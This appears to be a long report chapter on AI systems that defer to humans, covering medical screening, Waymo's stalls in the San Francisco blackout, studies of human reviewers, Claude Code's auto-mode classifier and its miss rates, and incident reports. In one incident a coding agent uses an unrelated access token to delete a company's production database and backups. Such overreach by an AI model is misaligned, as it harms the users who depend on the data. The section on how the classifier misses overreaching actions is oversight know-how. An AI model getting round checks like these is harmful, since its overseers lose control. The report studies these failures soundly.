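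Some patients are also more likely to be turned away than others. In the trial, people whose lenses were clouded by cataracts needed more attempts and more often needed drops. Among the 73 participants left out of the accuracy figures, 48% had a clouded lens or one that the graders couldn't assess, compared with 10% of the others. Black participants made up 47% of those left out and 28% of the rest. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but in a simple comparison of those two percentages, chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about one in a thousand trials. However, the 73 include the 40 people without a completed grade, so these figures don't show exactly whom IDx-DR rejected.

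### When the specialist is in another town

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a Google system to detect diabetic eye disease. They found that conditions in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. In a bright room, for example, pupils shrink and less light reaches the camera. The system rejected many photographs, and the clinics had to send those patients elsewhere.

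A rejection rate that looks harmless in a trial can be a heavy burden where specialists are scarce. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million. If a program rejected 4% of them, as IDx-DR did in its trial, each of the 200 specialists would get 540 extra patients a year. If it rejected 20%, each would get 2,700. These figures exclude patients in whom the program found disease. Some patients would have to travel far for the second appointment, and some would not go.

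A larger prospective test in Thailand's national screening programme included 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. As a safeguard, regional retina specialists checked every image the program had read. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, but that figure combines suspected disease, unreadable photographs and poor eyesight. To measure the burden of rejecting unclear inputs, a health service has to count the unreadable photographs separately.

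### Breast screening that passes on the uncertain cases

In breast screening, the main reason to let a program decide some cases is the radiologists' workload. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists in the German programme must read each mammogram independently, and sometimes a conference must settle the result. Radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer. There are already too few radiologists, and recent guidelines recommend screening women in more age groups.

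*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposes decision referral and evaluates it on past mammograms. The program decides the cases it is highly certain about and refers the rest to a radiologist. One part of the program clears normal exams, and another checks later for cancers to keep sensitivity high.

The second part is needed because few of the women screened have cancer, so a program can miss many of the cancers while making very few errors overall. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and a radiologist who reads every exam finds 51 of them. A program then clears 6,000 exams on its own, including those of three women with cancer. Its selective risk is 3 in 6,000, or 0.05%, but it has missed 5% of the cancers. If the radiologist reads the remaining exams and finds 85% of their 57 cancers, that is about 48,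 down from 51. The later check would have to find about three more to make up the loss.

The loss would be smaller if the radiologist would also have missed the same three cancers. CoDoC, a system that Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, takes this into account by learning when to rely on a predictive model and when to defer to a clinician.

In the UK programme, two people read each mammogram and an arbitration step settles disagreements. On data from that programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the human readers at the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

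Google DeepMind describes the setting as hypothetical, and the same limit applies to any study of past mammograms. The records contain decisions that radiologists made when most of their exams were easy. If two thirds of the exams were removed, leaving mostly difficult ones, the same radiologists might look more carefully or tire sooner. Researchers doing a retrospective study have to assume that the radiologists would decide as before. Measuring any change requires a prospective trial in which radiologists work with the program's referrals.

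### Where a driverless car may drive and how it stops

When an AI system abstains on a mammogram, the image can usually wait until a radiologist is free, but a self-driving car that stops to request help may already be blocking a road. The decision to abstain therefore has to include how the car will wait.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). It defines the operational design domain as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". The domain can be limited by area, weather, time of day and road type. One example in the standard is a system designed only for freeways with slow traffic, fair weather and good lane markings. An automated taxi service that declines a trip outside its domain is abstaining by rejecting an input.

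Conditions can also change during a trip. The standard defines the minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. It corresponds to the safe stop an agent makes when nobody can take over. At levels 4 and 5, the car must be able to reach this condition without a human driver. In one of the standard's examples, a car in a city centre has a fault, turns on its hazard lights, parks at the side of the road and calls for help. The definition also covers a car that just stops in its path.

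The 2021 edition is current, although the equivalent ISO text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard for an acceptable stop. The present wording refers only to the risk of a crash. A car that stops across a fire station's exit might be very unlikely to crash but could still do a great deal of harm.

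A car can also request remote assistance, which the standard defines as information or advice from a person elsewhere that helps the car continue its trip. The car still does all the driving. While it waits for an answer, it may be neither driving nor in a minimal risk condition. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over.

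### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day.

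In a later filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights go dark, and the cars have no notable trouble |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
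| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service and hurries to park or recall its cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some of the stops had other causes, including ordinary traffic.

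The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but according to Waymo's figures, that is the number of stops rather than cars. SFCTA counts at least 63 cars that had to be retrieved manually. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and getting in firefighters' way at two fires, including the one at the substation.

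The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo response during storms topic of San Francisco hearing*. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, as quoted in Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. The cars had referred their cases to Waymo's remote staff, but some of the work fell to police and firefighters, who had never agreed to do it.

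Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 people at a time assist its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the power cut. If staffing was similar then, each person covered more than 35 cars on average.

That can be enough if the cars need help at different times. Suppose each of the 829 cars requests help in 2% of minutes. If the requests are independent, about 17 cars request help in an average minute, and more than 30 almost never do. If a shared cause makes every car request help in the same 2% of minutes, the average is still about 17, but all 829 cars need help at once. Laboratory tests rarely reveal this problem because they give a system one case at a time and report the average rejection rate.

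Even a small excess of requests soon causes long waits. If the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, 150 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. The queue stops growing only when so many cars are stuck that few are left to send new requests. Smith points out that some of the robotaxis were also blocking each other. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival may then tell a car to go while the car blocking it is still waiting for an answer.

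CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed, whereas Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. The cause affects the remedy, since extra staff can't help a car that has no connection to them. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. If Waymo's account is correct, his assessment seems right, because each car did what its designers intended when it was unsure, and the problem arose because hundreds did so at once.

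### A threshold that depends on the queue

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and that they worked well in smaller power cuts. The penalty for handing a case over, r in the earlier threshold formula, is small when one car waits ten seconds for an answer. When hundreds of cars are waiting and an ambulance is behind one of them, r is much larger, so the threshold should be lower. Waymo's cars seem to have kept sending requests as if r had not changed.

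Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as having a blackout, and an internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. This should shorten the queue for remote assistance, but it also removes a human check. The added risk depends on how often remote staff used to tell a car not to go, and Waymo did not give that number in its account of the power cut.

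Others want a stronger system for receiving the requests. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules on remote operations, including backup for catastrophic failures. California adopted some rules of this kind in April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report when their cars become immobilised. Some provisions took effect at once, and the state is phasing in the others.

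A remedy for blackouts may not help with other disruptions. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to the San Francisco waterfront for the fireworks, and several driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes. Some reportedly ran out of battery power. Tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic, and some cars took three to four hours to remove, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The mayor asked the state to make companies keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes and show through testing that their cars can cope with large events.

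In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The order effectively removed freeways from the cars' operational design domain. This is a blunt remedy because it also rules out the many miles of freeway with no construction. But a construction zone can appear overnight on a permitted road, so a list of permitted roads can't keep a car away from one. The car has to recognise the zone in time to leave the freeway or stop somewhere safe.

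### What the field records leave out

The IDx-DR trial identified the ten people with disease among those rejected because every participant also had a second examination. An ordinary clinic would have to follow up its rejected patients to learn how many had the disease or how many ever saw a specialist.

The records of the power cut also don't show what the waiting cars would have done if they had gone ahead without asking. The checks delayed traffic and prevented nothing if the remote staff approved every request, but they may have prevented several crashes if the staff told one car in a hundred to wait. Waymo could find out by having each car record what it would have done on its own and comparing that with the answer it received.

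It is also unclear how much of the congestion the cars caused. Human drivers were stuck too, police had to direct traffic by hand, and the city advised people to stay at home. A fair estimate would require comparing streets with and without stalled robotaxis, or counting how often human drivers blocked an intersection for two minutes. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, acknowledges that San Francisco's records can't fully show how the cars affected emergency response, so there may have been more than the three known cases.

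Waymo holds much of the evidence. At a hearing on 9 January, it declined to say how many cars had stalled because it considered the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It published the number of stops three weeks later, but at the hearing in March it still would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. The published count also omits stops shorter than two minutes, though a 90-second stop at a busy intersection could hold up a bus and everyone behind it.

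One power cut in one city can't show how often such failures will happen or how bad the next one will be. Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, which could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo could gather some of that evidence by running a drill that replays the requests from 20 December at twice the original rate, with half the remote staff cut off, and measuring how long each car would have to wait.

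## Studies of the people who receive rejected cases

Waymo's remote staff fell behind because hundreds of cars sent requests for help at once, but a person with plenty of time can also decide a case badly. The value of handing over a case depends on the receiver's accuracy, which designers often estimate from decisions that people made on their own. Experiments have tested whether people decide the same way when a system passes them the case.

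### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make its human operators more important and also less able to do their job. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones.

Operators also lose the practice that would help them with those tasks. Skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a machine may be nearly a beginner when they take over. They usually take over when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than normal. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

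Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Abstention avoids this problem for the cases a system rejects, because the system alerts the person. But the person still has to notice, unprompted, any errors the system misses.

Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. She concludes that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. She bases her argument on earlier research and experience in industrial plants, so her paper doesn't show how large these effects are with modern AI models.

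### People who know that a system has abstained

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people to look for animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The photographs were all ones that an AI system had declined to classify, though the participants didn't know that. Each person judged 80 photographs, 20 with each of four messages. The researchers chose the photographs so that the system's best guess was right for exactly half.

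| Message with the photograph | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures are calculated from the published averages. People did best when they were told that the system had abstained but weren't told its guess. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, though they did not measure how long people looked at each photograph.

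The predictions did harm because people and the system struggled with the same photographs. Without seeing a prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the system would have classified correctly and on only 50.5% of the others. Correct predictions therefore often matched what people already thought, while wrong ones came when people were unsure. Compared with showing no message, showing only the prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the prediction was correct and lowered it by 8.7 points when the prediction was wrong.

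The experiment also shows why a person's average accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on rejected cases. On the wider set of photographs used to tune the system, individual volunteers were right 96% of the time. Part of the gap arose because the experiment used different people and deliberately included many of the system's errors, but the rejected photographs were plainly hard for people too. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results would carry over to other tasks or to experts.

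A medical experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which are treated differently. An AI model predicted each condition separately. For one group of clinicians, it withheld the predictions most likely to do harm and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The results below cover only those predictions, about 89% of which were wrong.

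| | Treatment decisions right | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI shows its prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI abstains | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Abstention prevented the unneeded treatments that the bad predictions had caused, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw those predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the model's abstention on a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it. The researchers had tried to prevent this by making each clinician in the abstention group confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

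The comparison between the two AI groups is stronger than the comparison with the no-AI baseline, because the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to the AI groups. Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the difference from the baseline. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed only slightly more treatments when the model abstained, which suggests that training might help. But they were also more often physicians and tended to be older, so their experience with the tools may not be the reason.

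The system in the Serengeti experiment either gave a single answer or withheld it, whereas the medical model answered some questions about a patient and declined others. An agent does something similar when it finishes the safe parts of a task and leaves one step undone, and a user may assume that it has dealt with everything it didn't mention. Retrospective tests of clinical referral don't capture either effect.

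### People who check a system's answer

People often accept a system's wrong answer when they would have done better alone, a tendency known as automation bias. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured it in 46 dermatology physicians. Each physician answered 16 questions, then saw an AI model's answers with cited sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

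Physicians resisted wrong advice well unless a citation seemed to support it. When a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so the cases with convincing citations may also have been harder. Still, including evidence for the system's answer in a hand-over can make the receiver worse at catching an error.

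The AI was probably more accurate alone than the physicians were with its help. The published rates imply that the AI was right on about 88% of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the citations. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials in which doctors working with an AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. A doctor may still do better on the cases that a model rejects, but a designer can't assume this.

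Some studies find less harm. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), seeing the AI's answer made pathologists less accurate in only 0.6% of observations, compared with 3.1% of the dermatologists' decisions. Both percentages depend on how often the AI was wrong, because a very accurate model rarely misleads people, even if they accept everything it proposes.

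There is less experimental evidence on how people review AI-written code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eyes as they reviewed four short Python files with planted faults, in which some sections were labelled as AI-written. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers looked longer at labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly overall. It also cites research by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well, which fits Bainbridge's concern about skills. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still called for controlled studies of fatigue and automation bias among people who review AI-written changes.

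### Approval fatigue in coding agents

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than most systems refer cases to a person. Claude Code originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August.

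Most of the requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Switching off the prompts is better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. People are more likely to want changes to a plan than to a single command, but the figure shows that users will object to something they have read.

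The prompts themselves are part of the problem. Most of those in deployed products show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks as the least informative format. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting depends on noticing that something is going wrong, and Bainbridge thought people do this kind of monitoring badly.

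### A classifier in place of the prompts

Anthropic responded with auto mode, a form of output rejection in which a classifier judges actions that could do serious damage before the agent carries them out. The classifier, itself a language model, receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve a harmful action, or the results that tools return, which may contain an attacker's text.

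A quick first check tends to block, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first flags. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands over to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

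In March, Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in staff members' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The first check alone would have missed 6.6% of the 52 overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Anthropic accepted more misses to cut wrongful rejections to about one twentieth of that level. The 17% miss rate amounts to about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to.

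Unclear instructions make that mistake more likely. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the permitted scope or risk level unclear, and it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to the harder tasks. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, so the current rate may be lower.

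### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them.

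| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Having them review everything it passed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, a small benefit for reading every prompt. However, people might read more carefully if they saw fewer prompts.

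The design is good for studying how people respond to a dangerous command they don't expect. Each tester met only one, in the middle of other work, and testers who knew the study's purpose would have looked for it. But this was a test environment, and some testers may have approved commands that they would have refused on their own computers. The results also don't include how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands, which is needed to judge how well either performed.

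Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in the post announcing the new default. An outside team could repeat the study with its own commands. The gap is so large that modest flaws in the study are unlikely to reverse it, but the exact figures may not apply to developers protecting their own work.

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but if testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline comes from a change in which testers remained.

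Anthropic also compared user sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions involved real work with real stakes, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different tasks.

### Whether a clearer request helps

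People caught far more in two experiments with more informative prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied actions that look harmless until the reviewer knows what came before. In its example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer needs to know where the contents came from.

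They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each person judged six unsafe requests and six harmless ones.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
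| Same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

For the invoices, the reviewer learns from the consequence statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor, but must still compare this with the original limit. Most of the improvement comes from supplying the missing facts. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain, because the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either format.

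The experiment also assumed that the statement was correct, but in a separate test, the software that would produce it detected 89.2% of violations. A reviewer who gets used to its warnings may take a prompt without one as a sign of safety, much as the clinicians seem to have done when the model gave no answer.

Even the best of these prompts took reviewers twice as long to judge as the short description. At 100 prompts a day, a reviewer would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27. Few people would keep that up, so the more informative prompts make sense only if they are rare.

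However, giving people fewer prompts isn't enough to make them strict. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of those seven. In another group, a model approved eight safe actions and left the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task, to the person. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so removing easy prompts brought no improvement. The session was probably too short for much fatigue to develop.

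A third group set its own rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. These participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan counted an action as excessive if the task did not call for it, even if it did no harm, so some of those approvals may have been deliberate. For example, an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight could seem helpful.

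None of these experiments tests the hand-over message that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend, which states the condition the agent could not meet and the decision it needs from the person. Hossain and colleagues come closest, and their results support including the relevant facts. The dermatology study is a reason to leave out the system's argument for an answer in which it has low confidence.

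### Backstop or weak filter

People who consider human review a necessary backstop can point to the classifier's 17% miss rate and its much worse results on ambiguous tasks. Also, only the user knows what "clean up my branches" was meant to cover. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later response to Bainbridge, argues more generally that many of the safety measures designers create succeed because of the same variability in human work that designers try to remove.

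*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) takes the opposing view, arguing that reviewers have limited attention and that sending them more actions can make a system less safe. The tester study suggests how. A filter might send a reviewer all the dangerous actions, but among so many others that the reviewer catches only 5% of them. If it sent only half the dangerous actions, and the reviewer stayed alert enough to catch 17% of those, the reviewer would catch 8.5% of the total.

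The evidence favours the second view for routine commands, where people add little to a decent automatic check. It doesn't justify removing people from decisions that depend on what the user wants, because the user can state a preference that a classifier would have to guess. Requests for these decisions should be rare and include the relevant facts. Hard limits on what the agent can access are a better defence against actions nobody should approve, since they don't depend on anyone's attention. When Anthropic confined Claude Code's commands to a restricted area of the computer, permission prompts also fell by 84%.

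When requests are rare, reviewers get little practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described. A company could run occasional drills in which a harmless test prompt looks dangerous, as in the tester study, and tell the reviewer immediately afterwards what they missed. It would have to use them sparingly and make clear that they are drills, because Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a system's apparent failure rate to keep operators alert would make them stop trusting it.

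## What incident and accident reports show

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking software to car-rental firms, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. No approval prompt or access limit stopped it. Reports of accidents like this one can show where a real system lacked a check or had one that failed, and what people changed afterwards.

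### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane, the company's founder, posted an account about 30 hours later. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it met a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
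3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete volumes.
4. It sent a single request to Railway's programming interface (API), which deleted the production volume and the backups stored with it. This took nine seconds.

The latest backup Crane could recover was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from payments, calendars and emails.

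In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the deletion request and the powerful token. Abdelwahab adds that Railway's dashboard already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, while the API carried them out immediately.

Reports disagree about the agent's instructions. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent was optimising infrastructure and misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Because that request is unclear, an input bouncer might have asked which resources the user meant. According to Crane, the request was harmless and the danger arose only after the credential problem, so the check would have had to come just before the deletion. Crane's account is better supported, because Abdelwahab also writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database.

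The reports also disagree about how much data was recovered. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, but Abdelwahab writes that Railway restored all of it, and Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as "apparently in full". The reports probably differ because early ones relied on Crane's post, which he wrote before the recovery. Even with a full recovery, the rental firms had to work without their recent records for more than a day.

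When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it produced what he calls a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. A language model generates such an explanation from the conversation so far, which by then included the deletion and a request to account for it, so the confession is not evidence of the cause. The model could have written an equally fluent one whatever had led to the deletion. The command is evidence of what the agent did, but the claim that it "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging is a hypothesis. Someone could test it by rerunning the task many times with the volumes labelled more clearly.

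PocketOS lacked an effective output bouncer between the agent's request and the deletion. A check for required fields would have passed the request, which named a real volume, but a check for the user's explicit approval should have blocked it. The position of the check also matters, because the agent sent the request with a general command-line program, and a check attached only to a list of named tools could have missed it. Railway's API was the one point the request had to pass through.

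Railway now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours and also delays deleting the backups. The delay makes a wrong deletion much less harmful if somebody notices in time, but it doesn't reject any deletions, and it doesn't cover every kind. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data after a command inside the database asked for the same kind of recovery. A reply called this a very different scenario, because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume.

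### Invented citations in a court filing

Crane complains that the agent's safety rules were only text that the model was supposed to follow. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had a similar problem with its rules for lawyers. In April 2026, it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court with about 42 inaccuracies, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reported that they included fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities. The opposing law firm found the errors, and Sullivan & Cromwell blamed AI for some but not all of them.

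Sullivan & Cromwell had two checks that should have caught the fabrications. Its policy required lawyers to verify AI-generated content before using it, according to Solicitor News (2026), and a second review covered legal citations. The firm admitted that its staff had not followed the policy and the second review had missed the errors. It then reviewed its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it attributed to AI. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reported that the firm was considering whether to improve its training and review.

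Simply looking up the citations in a reliable service would have caught the invented cases. *Parade of Horribles* (NWSidebar, 2026) reports that a federal court in Oregon recommends this step. A program could do it before every filing, but it would have to reject any citation it can't find. The faulty check that Bhardwaj and colleagues described did not do that.

A lookup can't establish that a real case supports the lawyer's argument, so someone still has to read the passage. But the firm could have held back safely by removing any citation it couldn't verify or by filing the motion later, although a delay does more harm when the motion is urgent.

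### A faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

A system without machine learning can also lack an input check. The Boeing 737 MAX's engines are larger than the previous model's and mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, such as those close to a stall, they make the control column lighter to pull than US rules allow. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is too high, MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail. The original version relied on a single sensor for that angle, according to a review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020).

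On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a miscalibrated sensor. Its false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, false data from one sensor also activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

The unit that passes the sensor readings to the flight computer checks for faults only in the electrical circuit. The circuit can work even when the sensor is miscalibrated or its vane is bent, so the unit can label a wrong reading "valid". The FAA calls this "valid erroneous" data and gives the Lion Air sensor as an example.

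MCAS also activated repeatedly while the false reading continued. Each time the pilots corrected the stabiliser with an electric switch, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switch. Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position. After several pushes, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

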